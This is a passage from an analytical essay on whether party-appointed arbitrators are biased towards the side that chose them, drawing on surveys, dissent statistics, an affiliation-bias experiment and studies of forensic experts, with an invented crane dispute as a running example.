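He also admitted that, although he had told the lawyer who appointed him that he would decide on the merits, he "could not help feeling influenced" by knowing why the lawyer had picked him. Paulsson describes a similar admission by a Miami lawyer, who wrote in a dissent in a case against Costa Rica that he had worked hard to neutralise the effect of his appointment but still felt "an uncomfortable aura of conflict". Neither account shows that the appointment changed a result. Both suggest that an honest arbitrator can feel a pull towards one side, and one who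 doesn't notice it will not try to correct for it.

### Why each side might choose a partisan

Two parties may both prefer a neutral tribunal and still fail to get one. The arbitrator Fernández-Armesto (2012), in *Salient Issues of International Arbitration*, compared the choice to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two people does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, both end up worse off than if neither had. In Rogers's summary of the comparison, both parties could select impartial arbitrators, but neither wants to risk being the only one to do so.

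Some invented figures show how this could happen in the crane dispute. Suppose a tribunal with two neutral appointees would award Halvorsen $6 million on average. A partisan sitting opposite a neutral moves the award $2 million in favour of the company that appointed him, while two partisans cancel each other out. Each partisan also costs each company $500,000 in quarrels and delay. The table shows what Halvorsen keeps and what Costa Verde spends with these costs included.

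| | Costa Verde appoints a neutral | Costa Verde appoints a partisan |
|---|---|---|
| **Halvorsen appoints a neutral** | Halvorsen keeps $6m; Costa Verde spends $6m | Halvorsen keeps $3.5m; Costa Verde spends $4.5m |
| **Halvorsen appoints a partisan** | Halvorsen keeps $7.5m; Costa Verde spends $8.5m | Halvorsen keeps $5m; Costa Verde spends $7m |

If Costa Verde appoints a neutral, Halvorsen does better with a partisan, because it keeps $7.5 million instead of $6 million. If Costa Verde appoints a partisan, Halvorsen still does better with a partisan, because it keeps $5 million instead of $3.5 million. The same reasoning applies to Costa Verde. So both appoint partisans, and each ends up $1 million worse off than if both had appointed neutrals.

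The result depends on how far a partisan arbitrator can move the award. With these costs, appointing one is worthwhile only if he moves it by more than $500,000. If he could move it by only $300,000, both companies would appoint neutrals even without a rule requiring it.

Unlike the prisoners, companies can also escape the dilemma by making a binding agreement. When they sign the contract, neither knows what the dispute will be about, and Paulsson asks why either should expect to choose arbitrators more shrewdly than its opponent. A neutral default would put them in the top-left cell unless both agreed to leave it. But if the dilemma fully explained why companies appoint their own arbitrators, many more would already have written such an agreement into their contracts.

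### The case for keeping the choice

Brower and Rosenberg argue mainly from legitimacy, since they expect losers to accept an award more readily from a tribunal they helped to create. In a piece of his own for the American Bar Association, Brower adds that the parties and their lawyers know better than any institution what expertise their dispute needs. He also regards party appointment as a merit system, in which arbitrators in effect stand for election in every new case. A fixed list, he argues, would encourage candidates to lobby the institution that controls it.

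Brower and Rosenberg also cite two centuries of treaties as evidence that parties have an established right to appoint, but the history supports them less than it seems to. Menon (2016), in *Adjudicator, Advocate, or Something in Between?*, explains that orators in ancient Greece called party-appointed arbitrators "friends", and that they were often relatives or supporters of the party. Their first task was to arrange a compromise, and they gave a decision only if that failed. The fact that a partisan can help settle a dispute doesn't show that he should have a vote in deciding it.

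In the ASA Bulletin, Schneider defends something close to the Greek idea. He disputes Paulsson's first premise and suggests that a party may not need confidence in all three arbitrators. It may be enough for the party to trust the neutral chair and know that one other member, "a friend (not an agent!)", has some sympathy for it. A friend can tell a party an unpleasant truth while making sure it hurts no more than necessary. This seems a realistic account of what many parties want. But Halvorsen also has to accept Costa Verde's friend as a judge, and Schneider doesn't say when such sympathy becomes a problem.

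Alexis Mourre, an arbitrator who replied to the lecture in Wolters Kluwer's *Are unilateral appointments defensible?*, emphasises the parties' control over the presiding arbitrator. The two appointees usually help choose that person after consulting their own sides, which takes time an institution could not spend. Mourre also warns that if institutions made all the appointments, arbitrators would begin to court them and might turn into "arbitral politicians". Arbitrators who want more work would therefore still have a reason to please whoever appoints them, but the appointer would not be a party to the case.

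The historical argument about states is stronger. Veeder was at first persuaded by the critics, but by April 2013 he had concluded that party appointment was the "keystone" of international arbitration. By his account, the *Alabama* dispute would have had no tribunal without it. A somewhat partial tribunal may be much better than none, especially between governments that could otherwise fight. This is a good reason to let states have party appointees if they insist on them. It doesn't justify the same default for a crane contract, where both companies want to avoid each other's courts and would probably still arbitrate if an institution chose the tribunal.

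Paulsson is most troubled by the defence that parties need to appoint arbitrators because they distrust institutions. He calls this distrust "Kryptonite". A party that fears an institution will appoint someone lazy, incompetent or corrupt has reason to want at least one arbitrator it trusts, because nobody can appeal the award. Paulsson says institutions must earn enough confidence to remove this fear. Until they do, taking away the parties' choice could replace an open source of bias with a hidden one.

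### Does popularity answer a charge of bias?

Users clearly like the practice, and the evidence goes beyond the confidence that most respondents expressed in the 2017 Berwin Leighton Paisner survey. According to the American Bar Association, 76% of respondents to the 2012 Queen Mary survey wanted each side to choose one of the two arbitrators who sit with the chair. Support was 83% among private practitioners and 71% among in-house lawyers. It was lowest among arbitrators, who take part in the deliberations, but 66% of them still favoured the practice.

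Parties also choose party appointment when they don't have to. In 2009 the LCIA made 502 appointments under rules that left the choice to the institution unless the parties agreed otherwise. Mourre reports that the parties or their appointees selected 253 of those arbitrators. In 2016, according to figures in Wolters Kluwer, the institution selected 197 of 469. The parties had to depart from the default, so simple inertia can't explain this, though lawyers may have copied a familiar clause without much thought.

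These figures are hard to reconcile with the prisoner's dilemma explanation. The Queen Mary question covered both parties' appointments, so respondents who favoured party appointment were favouring it for their opponents too. Most seem to prefer a tribunal that both sides helped choose to one chosen by an institution. They may distrust institutions, or each may believe that they are better than their opponents at picking arbitrators, which cannot be true of everyone.

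The surveys don't show that users would abandon arbitration over the issue. In Queen Mary's 2015 survey, choosing arbitrators ranked fourth among arbitration's most valuable features, behind enforceable awards, avoiding particular courts and legal systems, and flexibility.

Both parties may feel confident in party appointment because each expects a favour, so its popularity does not show that appointees are impartial. Popularity can support an argument from consent. If Halvorsen and Costa Verde both understand the risk and accept it, neither has much of a complaint afterwards, but outsiders have not accepted it. Rogers objects that defenders of party appointment think almost entirely about legitimacy in the parties' eyes. Her objection is most serious in investment cases, where taxpayers may have to pay an award and had no part in choosing the tribunal.

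### Do partisans defeat themselves?

The defenders' best reply to the charge of bias itself is that an obvious partisan loses credibility with the other arbitrators, as some American lawyers told Byrne. Mourre says users now widely understand that "hired guns do them more harm than good", so they look for arbitrators whom colleagues will respect. Paulsson similarly warned in 2009 that two respected arbitrators might shut an outsider with partisan views out of their real discussion. If this is right, a partisan has very little influence on the award, and the dilemma in the table disappears.

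The reply works best against openly partisan arbitrators, such as one Fernández-Armesto described who stood up during a hearing to make a passionate speech against the opposing lawyer. It works less well against a discreet arbitrator whose colleagues trust her. The 2017 Wolters Kluwer post argues that if improper behaviour is too subtle for the other members to notice, its effect on the decision is doubtful. But a colleague who seems fair is more persuasive than one who seems partisan, so unnoticed behaviour may have the largest effect.

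Rogers mentions a French case that illustrates the danger. In 2015 the Paris Court of Appeal annulled a unanimous award of €403 million to the businessman Bernard Tapie. The arbitrator he had appointed, a former senior judge, had concealed "old, close and repeated links" with Tapie and his lead lawyer. The court found that this arbitrator had used his standing to overshadow the other two, who deferred to him out of convenience, blind trust, prejudice or even incompetence. One case cannot show how often this happens, but in this one a partisan arbitrator gained influence because his colleagues did not treat him as partisan.

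Mourre concedes that many party appointees tend to favour the side that appointed them, more or less subtly. He sees nothing wrong with an arbitrator making sure the tribunal fully considers that side's arguments, since someone has to notice what the other arbitrators overlook.

### The devil's advocate

Rogers develops this last idea into a different defence of party appointment. She thinks critics worry too much about the biases of individual arbitrators and too little about groupthink, in which a group that values civility and consensus fails to consider obvious objections. One proposed remedy is to appoint a devil's advocate, a member whose job is to challenge whatever the others seem to agree on. Rogers argues that party-appointed arbitrators already do this job. They also bring each side's background to the tribunal and counterbalance each other.

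If Dahl and Tan quickly agree that the inspection logs prove poor maintenance, Rojas has a reason to ask whether Halvorsen's own engineers had recommended the inspection schedule. If the early agreement had gone against Halvorsen, Dahl would have had the same reason to look for a flaw. A tribunal of three polite neutrals might have no member with that motivation to challenge an early agreement.

Rogers doesn't mean this to permit the old American partisanship. Her limits on leaks, procedural favours and dissents written to please the appointing party still apply, and they rule out the worst conduct in the Alaska case.

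The comparison with a devil's advocate is imperfect. That role usually rotates, and whoever holds it challenges every consensus, while Rojas has a motive to challenge only those that hurt Costa Verde. If all three arbitrators drift towards splitting the difference to avoid an argument, the two party appointees might not object. A devil's advocate can also argue a point without believing it and then vote the other way. Rogers's proposal seems most convincing if party appointees do the same, pressing their side's neglected arguments as hard as they can and then voting as they would if a stranger had made them. It gives no reason to accept an arbitrator who can't switch from arguing for a side to judging impartially.

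### Can two partisans add up to a neutral tribunal?

If neither appointee can make it, the defenders can still say that the two biases cancel out. Suppose the evidence supports an award of $6 million, Dahl pulls Tan towards $12 million, and Rojas pulls her equally hard towards zero. Tan may well end up at $6 million.

Now suppose that the evidence supports the full $12 million. Dahl cannot pull the award higher, because Halvorsen has claimed no more than that, but Rojas can still pull it down. Two equally partisan arbitrators therefore produce an award that is too low when Halvorsen deserves everything it claimed and, by the same reasoning, too high when it deserves nothing. They favour whichever company has the weaker case, even though they treat the two companies equally.

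Schneider sees some good in this kind of bargaining, because a concession may persuade the loser to pay voluntarily and help the two companies keep doing business. Halvorsen could sensibly accept less in a settlement for those reasons, but in an arbitration the tribunal would be giving up Halvorsen's money without asking it.

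## Do party-appointed arbitrators dissent in favour of the side that chose them?

Arbitrators deliberate in private, so nobody outside the tribunal finds out when one agrees to a lower award so that another will sign it. A dissenting opinion, in which an arbitrator explains in writing why they disagree with the majority, is one of the few public signs of how an individual voted. Researchers have therefore searched dissents for evidence of bias. They have mostly studied investment cases, since companies usually keep commercial awards confidential.

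The best-known count is by Albert Jan van den Berg, an arbitrator who reviewed about 150 investment awards and decisions published up to the end of 2008. In 34 of them, or about 22%, a party-appointed arbitrator wrote a separate opinion. All of those arbitrators had been appointed by a side that lost at least in part. In *Charles Brower's problem with 100 per cent* (2015), a reply to his critics, van den Berg repeats his worry that investment arbitration may have reached the "mandatory dissent", which parties expect from their appointee whenever they lose. He wanted party appointees in these cases to stop publishing dissents until the profession had dealt with the problem.

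The law professor Sergio Puig later found a less one-sided pattern. Rogers reports that 65% of the 54 opinions Puig examined favoured the party that had appointed the author. The other 35% did not clearly favour either side, and none went against the appointing party. She also cites a lecture by the English arbitrator Alan Redfern on commercial cases at the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC). For 2001, Redfern could identify the dissenter in 22 cases, and all 22 dissenters had sided with the party that appointed them.

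### What counts as a dissent?

Brower and Rosenberg object that van den Berg counted opinions that barely disagreed with the award. Brower has a stake in the argument because he often dissents himself, and the trade magazine GAR has called some of his dissents "scathing". But some of their examples are persuasive. In *Wena v. Egypt*, Egypt's appointee agreed with the entire award and added two sentences saying he was not persuaded that interest should compound quarterly. In *AMT v. Zaire*, the supposed dissenter reached the same result as his colleagues on a different legal ground.

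In *The Politics of International Investment Arbitrators*, Rogers (2014) calculates that if Brower and Rosenberg are right about five of the 34 opinions, the share that favoured the appointing party falls from nearly 100% to about 85%. That calculation holds only if the five were dissents that did not help the appointing party. If they were not dissents, they should be removed from the total too, which leaves 29 out of 29.

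Van den Berg thinks the trivial opinions make matters worse, because an arbitrator who disagrees only about "peanuts" has no good reason to write separately. His example is *Salini v. Jordan*, in which Jordan's appointee wanted the claimants to pay two-thirds of the tribunal's costs for the final stage instead of half. The opinion favoured Jordan, but Jordan had won that stage and lost only on how to divide the costs. If a party counts as a loser whenever it gets less than it might have, almost any dissent in its favour will come from a loser's appointee. Van den Berg's finding is therefore more reliable about whom the dissents helped than about who lost.

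Rogers sees some value in opinions like the one in *Wena*. If Egypt's appointee had simply signed, Egypt might have assumed that the other two had outvoted him and that he had given in. Instead, he wrote two sentences explaining that he agreed with everything except the quarterly compounding. This may have made the loss easier for Egypt to accept.

### Is 22% a lot?

Brower and Rosenberg stress that 78% of van den Berg's cases had no dissent by a party appointee. Using his method, they found that the rate of such dissents had dropped to 12% in 2010. They also point to much higher dissent rates in national supreme courts. Van den Berg answers that litigants don't appoint supreme court judges, and that a fairer comparison is commercial arbitration, where he puts the rate at about 8%. That figure may be too low, since according to the Arbitration Association, a Russian professional body, 16%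 of ICC awards between 2009 and 2011 came with a dissent.

| Decisions | Share with a dissent | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Investment cases to 2008 | 22% | van den Berg |
| Investment cases in Puig's sample | about 15% | Rogers |
| Investment cases in 2010 | 12% | Brower and Rosenberg |
| ICC awards, 2009–2011 | 16% | Arbitration Association |
| US federal appeals courts, published decisions | 10% | Rogers |
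| European Court of Human Rights, all judgments | 13% | Rogers |
| The same court, cases that develop the law | about 42% | Rogers |
| High Court of Australia | 36% | Brower and Rosenberg |
| US Supreme Court | 62% | Brower and Rosenberg |

Rogers thinks the 42% figure may be a useful guide, because investment tribunals also face many new and difficult questions. She is more doubtful about the comparison with supreme courts, because they have more than three members who might disagree. The same doubt applies to the European court, which decides its important cases in panels of at least seven. American appeals courts usually sit in threes, but they have a large body of precedent to follow and do not hear the evidence afresh. None of these comparisons is close enough to show that 22% is too high or admirably low.

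The direction of the dissents matters more than their rate. Dissents by party appointees in a fifth of cases would not raise suspicion of bias if half of them had favoured the party that had not appointed the dissenter.

### What the pattern can show

If appointment had no effect on how arbitrators vote, and they disagreed only at random, a winner's appointee would dissent about as often as a loser's. The chance that all 34 dissents would favour the appointing party would then be about one in 17 billion, the same as the chance of 34 heads in a row. Even if five had gone the other way, a result so favourable to the appointing parties would come up only about once in 52,000 tries. The sample therefore seems big enough to rule out chance, even if some arbitrators wrote more than one of the opinions, though Rogers suggests that it is arguably too small.

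Nearly four-fifths of the awards in van den Berg's sample had no dissent. If appointees always voted for their own side, one of them would be outvoted in every case that went to a decision. If outvoted arbitrators also always wrote an opinion, every award would have a dissent.

A mixture of easy and close cases fits the figures much better. Suppose that in four cases out of five the evidence is clear enough for all three arbitrators to agree. In the remaining fifth, each appointee votes for the appointing side nine times in ten, and the presiding arbitrator is equally likely to go either way. If the three votes are independent, about 18% of all cases will have a dissent.

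Almost all of those dissents will come from the loser's appointee. If Halvorsen wins a close case by two votes to one, with Tan in the majority, the dissenter is Rojas if both appointees voted for their own sides and Dahl if both voted against them. The first has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, and the second 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01. So the loser's appointee dissents 81 times for every time the winner's appointee does, and 34 dissents would all come from the loser's appointee about two times in three. If appointees backed their own side only eight times in ten, the ratio would be 16 to 1, and the chance of such a run would still be about one in eight.

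This largely answers van den Berg's main question of why no arbitrator appointed by the winning side ever dissented. Brower and Rosenberg attribute dissents to the "shared outlook" of arbitrators and the parties that choose them. Van den Berg accepts that this may explain some dissents but doubts that it could explain all of them. On these assumptions it could, because a strong but imperfect lean towards the appointing party in a minority of cases is enough to make nearly all dissents favour that party.

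The same arithmetic gives the defenders only limited support, because it works equally well if the nine-in-ten lean comes from a wish to please the appointing party. A unanimous award does not show that the appointees were impartial either, since it may rest on the kind of compromise that Paulsson described. The high rate of unanimity shows that appointees seldom take a disagreement as far as a published dissent. That counts against van den Berg's fear of mandatory dissents, but it does not show how much the appointees influenced the awards they signed.

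### Loyalty or careful selection?

Puig (2016), in *Blind Appointments and International Arbitrators*, asks whether arbitrators are biased in favour of the party that nominates them and answers "probably yes!" He gives two reasons. The first, which he calls a selection effect, is that a party can pick someone who already holds helpful views, such as Lindqvist's long-held view on proof. The second, which he calls an affiliation effect, is that an arbitrator may favour a party because of the appointment itself, as Rojas would if she voted for Costa Verde because it gave her the job.

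Rogers defends party appointees against the charge of misconduct by pointing to how parties select them. If appointees regularly dissented in favour of the other side, she argues, the parties would have to be doing "an exceptionally poor job" of choosing them. Brower and Rosenberg likewise attribute the pattern of dissents in favour of the appointing party to good research by lawyers.

This is a convincing defence of individual arbitrators, but it also supports much of Paulsson's complaint about how parties choose them. If it is right, the dissents show that lawyers are good at finding people who will help their side.

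Kapeliuk (2022), in *Dissents in Investment Arbitration*, compared arbitrators' legal backgrounds with how often they dissented and found that the two seemed unrelated. She was testing whether investment arbitrators seldom dissent because so many of them come from civil law systems. Judges in common law countries such as England and the United States routinely publish dissents, while ordinary judges in continental Europe mostly may not. Kapeliuk takes her finding as some support for the view that arbitrators' relationships with the parties that appoint them are a main driver of dissents.

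Ruling out legal training does fairly little to explain why arbitrators dissent in favour of the party that appointed them. Training might have explained how often they dissent, but it was never likely to explain which side they favour. Ruling it out also leaves two explanations equally possible. Parties may choose arbitrators who already lean their way (selection), or arbitrators may favour a party because they know it appointed them (affiliation). Published awards can't easily separate the two, because every party appointee in them was chosen by a party and knew it. An experiment can separate them by assigning people to a side at random.

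### Does dissenting help an arbitrator's career?

If arbitrators dissent partly to win more work, we would expect parties to reward them for it. Peinhardt and Miller looked for such a reward in *Dissenting for career advancement* (2026). They began with the puzzle of why arbitrators dissent when investment tribunals do not have to follow earlier awards, which gives a dissent less chance of changing the law than it would have in many courts. Van den Berg had found only one award that mentioned a dissent from an earlier investment case, although he later admitted overlooking a footnote in another award.

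Martinez-Fraga and Samra (2012), in *A Defense of Dissents in Investment Arbitration*, point out that tribunals increasingly treat earlier awards as informal precedent, which gives arbitrators a legitimate reason to put a disagreement on record. They also doubt that counting dissents can establish their value. Peinhardt and Miller accepted that arbitrators may dissent out of conviction, but suspected that a dissent also advertises to future investors or states which way an arbitrator leans.

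The data cover 472 arbitrators and 4,472 appointments in investment cases decided by 2022, including work as a lawyer or expert witness as well as seats on tribunals. An arbitrator dissented in 14% of cases. Most arbitrators never dissented, 68 dissented once, and only 15 dissented more than once. Brower dissented most often, ten times, and leaving him out did not change the results.

The researchers compared the roles people held before and after their first dissent. In these cases, the claimant is the investor and the respondent is the state.

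| Role in a later case | Change after a first dissent, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Respondent's arbitrator | +28 | 13 to 42 |
| Claimant's arbitrator | +11 | 1 to 22 |
| President of the tribunal | −17 | −23 to −10 |
| Claimant's lawyer | −10 | −14 to −6 |
| Respondent's lawyer | −8 | −14 to −2 |
| Expert witness | −4 | −6 to −1 |

After dissenting in favour of the claimant, an arbitrator was 19 percentage points more likely to be appointed by a claimant later, and after dissenting in favour of the respondent, 27 points more likely to be appointed by a respondent. Dissents in either direction were associated with fewer appointments as president, the member whom both sides have to trust. Peinhardt and Miller call this the strongest evidence so far that arbitrators' dissents advertise their partisan leanings.

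They also warn that these are correlations. One difficulty is that the model takes each appointment as given and estimates which of the six roles it was. The changes across the six roles must therefore add up to zero, as they do, and an increase for one role need not mean more work in it. For example, an arbitrator might expect ten more jobs: four as a party's appointee, four as president and two as a lawyer. If she dissents and three of the presidencies then go to other people, she is left with seven jobs. Party appointments rise from 40% to 57% of her jobs, although there are still four of them.

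This may explain why an earlier study seemed to reach a different result. In an unpublished 2015 paper that Rogers summarises, the political scientist Anton Strezhnev found that arbitrators who dissented received fewer appointments as chair, but he found no link between dissents and later appointments by parties. Peinhardt and Miller have more recent cases and include arbitrations outside the World Bank's centre, so the practice may have changed or may differ between institutions. But both studies could be right if dissenters lose appointments as chair and keep their other work, in which case dissenting would not be rewarded.

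Arbitrators who dissent may also have differed from their colleagues before they dissented. An arbitrator whom states often appoint has more chances to dissent in a state's favour, and states might have kept appointing her even if she hadn't. Peinhardt and Miller adjust for gender, government or academic experience, the wealth of the arbitrator's country and the year, but not for the arbitrator's earlier roles. They acknowledge that the profession probably knew the views of Brower and of Brigitte Stern, whom states often appoint, before either first dissented.

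Some of their results also fit badly with the idea of advertising. They expected investors to hire lawyers who had dissented in investors' favour, but these dissenters appeared less often as claimants' lawyers afterwards. They also say their findings have yet to be reconciled with Weijia Rao's evidence that arbitrators tend to vote against their own reputations.

Peinhardt and Miller report that claimants' appointees favoured the claimant in 70% of their first dissents and respondents' appointees favoured the respondent in 76%, but in the same passage they write that "almost all dissents in our data favour the appointing party". These statements cannot both be right about the same set of opinions. Peinhardt and Miller judged which side each dissent favoured on balance, so the remaining 24% to 30% ought to have favoured the opponent, yet van den Berg and Puig found no such dissents. In a footnote,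 Peinhardt and Miller suggest that their figures may differ from van den Berg's because of the cases they included or how they classified them, and they describe their classification as relatively coarse. It would be unwise to cite the 70% and 76% as proof that appointees often dissent against the parties that chose them until somebody has reread those opinions.

Their evidence on what dissents are about is more reassuring than van den Berg's examples, because most dissenters were arguing about something that mattered. About 61% of dissents dealt with the merits of the case, 31% with whether the tribunal could hear it and 24% with damages, with some overlap. The dissent rate was fairly steady in cases that began before 2016 and then dropped sharply. Cases that divide a tribunal may take longer, so some dissents may not have appeared by 2022, but the researchers doubt that this explains such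 a sudden fall.

If dissents do work as advertisements, van den Berg's moratorium would end that advertising, but outsiders would also lose most of their evidence about how party appointees vote.

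## Does knowing who appointed you change your judgment?

The record of dissents can't show whether party appointees lean towards their own side because parties picked them for their views (selection) or because they know who appointed them (affiliation). To measure affiliation in a real case, a researcher would have to know how Rojas would have voted on the same evidence if Halvorsen had appointed her, and no award contains that information. Comparing her with arbitrators whom sellers appoint doesn't help, because they probably held different views from the start. Even an arbitrator whom both buyers and sellers have appointed is a poor test, since each side presumably chose her for cases where her views suited it.

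Published awards are also an incomplete record. Richer countries appear to win more investment disputes than poorer ones, but *Essays on Causal Inference and the International Investment Regime* (2018), a Harvard dissertation, finds that most of the gap arises because poorer countries settle more of their cases early, before a final ruling.

Random assignment avoids these problems. If a coin toss decides whether each person hears that the seller or the buyer appointed them, the two groups should be much alike in views, training and temperament. If the groups then decide the same case differently, by more than chance would explain, the cause must be what they heard about the appointment.

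### A survey of arbitrators

In *Affiliation Bias in Arbitration* (2017), Puig and Strezhnev used this method on arbitration professionals around the world. They collected e-mail addresses from arbitral institutions' lists and sent the questions in autumn 2015, according to *The David Effect and ISDS* (2017), their companion article on the same survey.

Each participant read a short account of a fictional dispute between a foreign investor and a state over an infrastructure project, and was asked to imagine sitting on the tribunal. The tribunal had already decided unanimously who won but still had to decide who should pay the legal costs. Each side wanted the other to pay all of them. Participants could make one side reimburse all or some of the other's costs, or leave each side to pay its own.

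The researchers randomly varied a few words about the appointment. Some participants read that the investor had appointed them, some that the state had, and some that the two parties had agreed on them. The rest read only that they were on the tribunal. The researchers also varied who had won and how wealthy the two countries were, independently of the appointment.

Participants were asked about costs for two reasons. First, an account with enough facts to decide the investor's claim would have been too long for a survey. Second, the arbitration rules in the hypothetical case left costs to the tribunal's discretion, with little precedent to follow, so participants could reasonably give different answers. If the law had dictated one answer, nearly everyone would have given it, regardless of who appointed them.

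In his 2016 blog post, Puig reported results from 266 participants, although the number is 257 in the later papers. Participants who thought one party had appointed them were roughly 20 percentage points more likely to shift costs to the other party than those with a blind appointment, who did not know which side had chosen them. Suppose Halvorsen wins the crane case, and half of arbitrators with a blind appointment would make Costa Verde pay Halvorsen's legal bill. An effect of this size would raise that share to about 70% among arbitrators who knew Halvorsen had appointed them.

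The 20-point estimate is rough. When the companion article compares two halves of the same sample, its estimates have standard errors of about six points. If the appointment result rests on groups of similar size, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 32 points, and smaller groups would widen that range.

Puig's post also contains a slip. After describing selection and then affiliation, it states that blinding appointments can directly address only the first, where it should read "the second". If nobody told Lindqvist that Halvorsen had chosen her, she would still believe that buyers must prove defects, so the selection effect would remain. Blinding would remove only the knowledge that might make her favour Halvorsen. Later in the post, Puig recommends blinding against affiliation effects, and the book chapter *Blind Appointments in Arbitration* also describes it as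 a mechanism against "affiliation bias".

### Objections to the experiment

Answering a survey is very different from deciding a case. Rogers quotes Susan Franck, who has run her own experiments on arbitrators, as contrasting the 30 or 40 minutes spent on a hypothetical question with the two or three years spent as a party's appointee. A real arbitrator has more time to notice and correct a bias, and more reason to be careful, because the costs can be large. Puig and Strezhnev cite median legal costs of about $3.1 million for claimants in investment cases and a median award of $10.5 million.

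A real arbitrator also spends those years knowing that the appointing party might hire her again. Participants in the survey had no fee to earn or client to please, yet the difference still appeared. Rogers, who is sceptical of much of this research, thinks the finding is important partly because the bias arose when the stakes were extremely low. It is unclear whether higher stakes would shrink or enlarge the effect.

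Franck and her colleagues also argue that the experiment failed to allow for how tribunals normally shift costs. Winning investors reliably recover their costs, while winning states do not. This would be a serious problem in a study of real awards, but here both the winner of the imaginary case and the party that had appointed the participant were assigned at random. If participants would normally make a losing state pay 70% of the time and a losing investor pay 30% of the time, both sides' appointees would start from those same rates, so the habit could not create a gap between them. It could affect where a gap appears, because if almost everyone already awards costs to a winning investor, the investor's appointee can do little more for it.

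The sample is a bigger worry. The researchers sent 28,832 e-mails, many to dead addresses. Only 628 people began the survey and 257 finished it. About 16% of those surveyed had sat in investor-state cases. Puig and Strezhnev argue that a low response rate distorts an experiment only if the people who reply react differently from those who don't. They also compared their participants with the arbitrators who had recently served at the World Bank's centre. Americans made up 27% of the participants but only about 16% of the centre's arbitrators.

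That difference could matter, because the American tradition long accepted partisan appointees, and Americans may have been more willing to favor the side that appointed them. But they can't account for the whole result. If only the Americans had shown this bias, they would have had to differ by about 74 points to produce an average difference of 20.

Participants also decided alone, and Puig and Strezhnev acknowledge that they cannot predict how a tribunal would decide after deliberating. They cite research in which group discussion reinforced people's biases, but allow that appointment biases may be different, since each side appoints an arbitrator and the two arbitrators' biases may offset each other.

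The main limit on the result is probably that the question was about costs, which seem easy to sway. In the companion article, the same participants were about 14 points more likely to make the loser pay when the winner came from the poorer group of countries, even though the parties' wealth had no bearing on the merits. Rogers suggests that an arbitrator's biases may cancel out, and sympathy for a poor opponent could offset loyalty to a rich appointing party. But if the poor party made the appointment, both biases would favor it.

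So the experiment is good evidence about rulings where the tribunal has wide discretion, such as costs and perhaps the timetable or the rate of interest. It is weaker evidence about how arbitrators decide factual questions, such as whether bad welding broke a crane. An arbitrator who leaned towards Costa Verde on costs might still accept a clear laboratory report against that party.

### Could affiliation alone explain the dissents?

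If affiliation is only as strong as it was in the survey, it would be unlikely to produce van den Berg's run of 34 one-sided dissents by itself. If it raised the chance of appointees voting for their own side from 50% to 70% in evenly balanced cases, and arbitrators voted independently, the chance that all 34 dissents would favour the appointing side would be only about one in 300.

Another factor therefore probably contributed. The most obvious is careful selection, but it could also be the hope of future appointments, which the survey left out. The calculation assumes that the appointment affects votes on the merits as much as votes on costs. If it affected votes on the merits much more, affiliation could explain more of the record.

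### Psychologists who believed one side had hired them

Psychologists and psychiatrists often testify in American courts about how dangerous a sex offender is, and the prosecution and the defence may each hire their own. Murrie and Boccaccini (2014), in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, describe field studies in which opposing experts assessed the same offenders with the same instruments and tended to give scores that helped the side that hired them. As with arbitrators, this could be due to selection, where each side chooses experts who already lean its way, or affiliation, where experts come to favour the side that hired them.

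Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues tested this in a 2013 experiment, *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess offenders from the same four case files. The researchers deceived the experts into believing they were consulting for one side, and chose at random whether that was the prosecution or the defence.

The experts scored each offender on the PCL-R and the Static-99R. The PCL-R is a checklist of psychopathic traits, scored from 0 to 40, that relies heavily on the examiner's judgment. The Static-99R is a more structured scale for estimating the risk that an offender will commit another sexual offence. Experts who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores than those who believed they were working for the defence.

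*Bias in the Court*, a Pacific Standard magazine article about the research, reports an average gap of about three points between the two sides' PCL-R scores in each of the three main cases. The researchers also paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, as might happen at trial. In nearly a third of these pairs, the prosecution's expert scored the offender more than six points higher.

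Those two figures also suggest how much the experts' scores varied for other reasons. A gap of six points is three above the average, and a gap of zero is three below it. If the gaps were spread evenly around the average, the defence's expert also gave the higher score in nearly a third of the pairs. Being hired by one side shifted the scores, but many experts still scored against the interests of the side they thought was paying them.

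The effect was weaker on the Static-99R, which Palo Alto University's *What Should Forensic Psychologists Know About PCL-R Training for Field Reliability Challenges* links to the scale requiring less subjective judgment. This fits the suspicion that arbitrators are easier to sway on costs than on questions with a clearer answer. But experts using a structured instrument can still choose how to present its results. In a survey of 109 evaluators, summarised in Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation*, those who usually worked for the defence were more likely to favour reporting methods that made the risk look as low as possible. These evaluators were not randomly assigned to a side, so selection may explain some or all of that difference.

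An arbitrator's position should make it easier to stay neutral than an expert's does. Rojas hears both companies' arguments, is paid from a fund to which both contribute, and has to defend her view to two colleagues. The psychologists believed they were working for one client, so we shouldn't assume that arbitrators would be biased to the same degree. But the psychologists also had a professional duty to be objective, and a belief about who had hired them was still enough to change their scores.

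### Auditors and private judgments

People who favour a client in public may know that they are shading the truth. Don Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman tested whether they do in *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* (2010). Some participants played auditors working for the buyer or the seller of a company and had to judge its value. The researchers compared the figures participants gave publicly with private judgments for which they had clear incentives to be objective.

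If the participants had only been doing their clients a favour, the bias should have largely disappeared from their private judgments. It didn't, and the researchers concluded that the participants believed their own slanted assessments. The participants were role-playing, so the experiment can't show how a professional auditor behaves over a long engagement, but it is evidence against the idea that someone who leans towards a client must be doing so on purpose.

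### Can a sincere arbitrator tell?

Puig suspects that affiliation affects arbitrators in the same way, as an implicit bias that persists even when they try to stay neutral. His experiment with Strezhnev can't confirm this, because a difference in rulings on costs doesn't show what the participants were thinking. Some may have favored the party that appointed them without noticing, while others may have consciously believed that an appointee should look after that party a little.

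The forensic experiment offers better evidence about self-knowledge. In follow-up surveys, Murrie and Boccaccini found that experts generally knew allegiance existed but often had a "blind spot" about their own vulnerability to it. According to Pacific Standard, the blind spot remained after the researchers sent participants their scores to compare with everyone else's.

This is a problem for rules that rely on arbitrators to judge their own impartiality, as the IBA guidelines partly do. Even an arbitrator who feels a pull, as Smit did, can't know how strong it is and may correct too little or too much.

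However, Halvorsen could not use these experiments to have Rojas removed. An average difference of 20 points could arise even if as many as four in five arbitrators would rule the same way whoever appointed them, and whether or not they knew who had. Neither Halvorsen nor Rojas herself can tell whether Rojas is one of those arbitrators.

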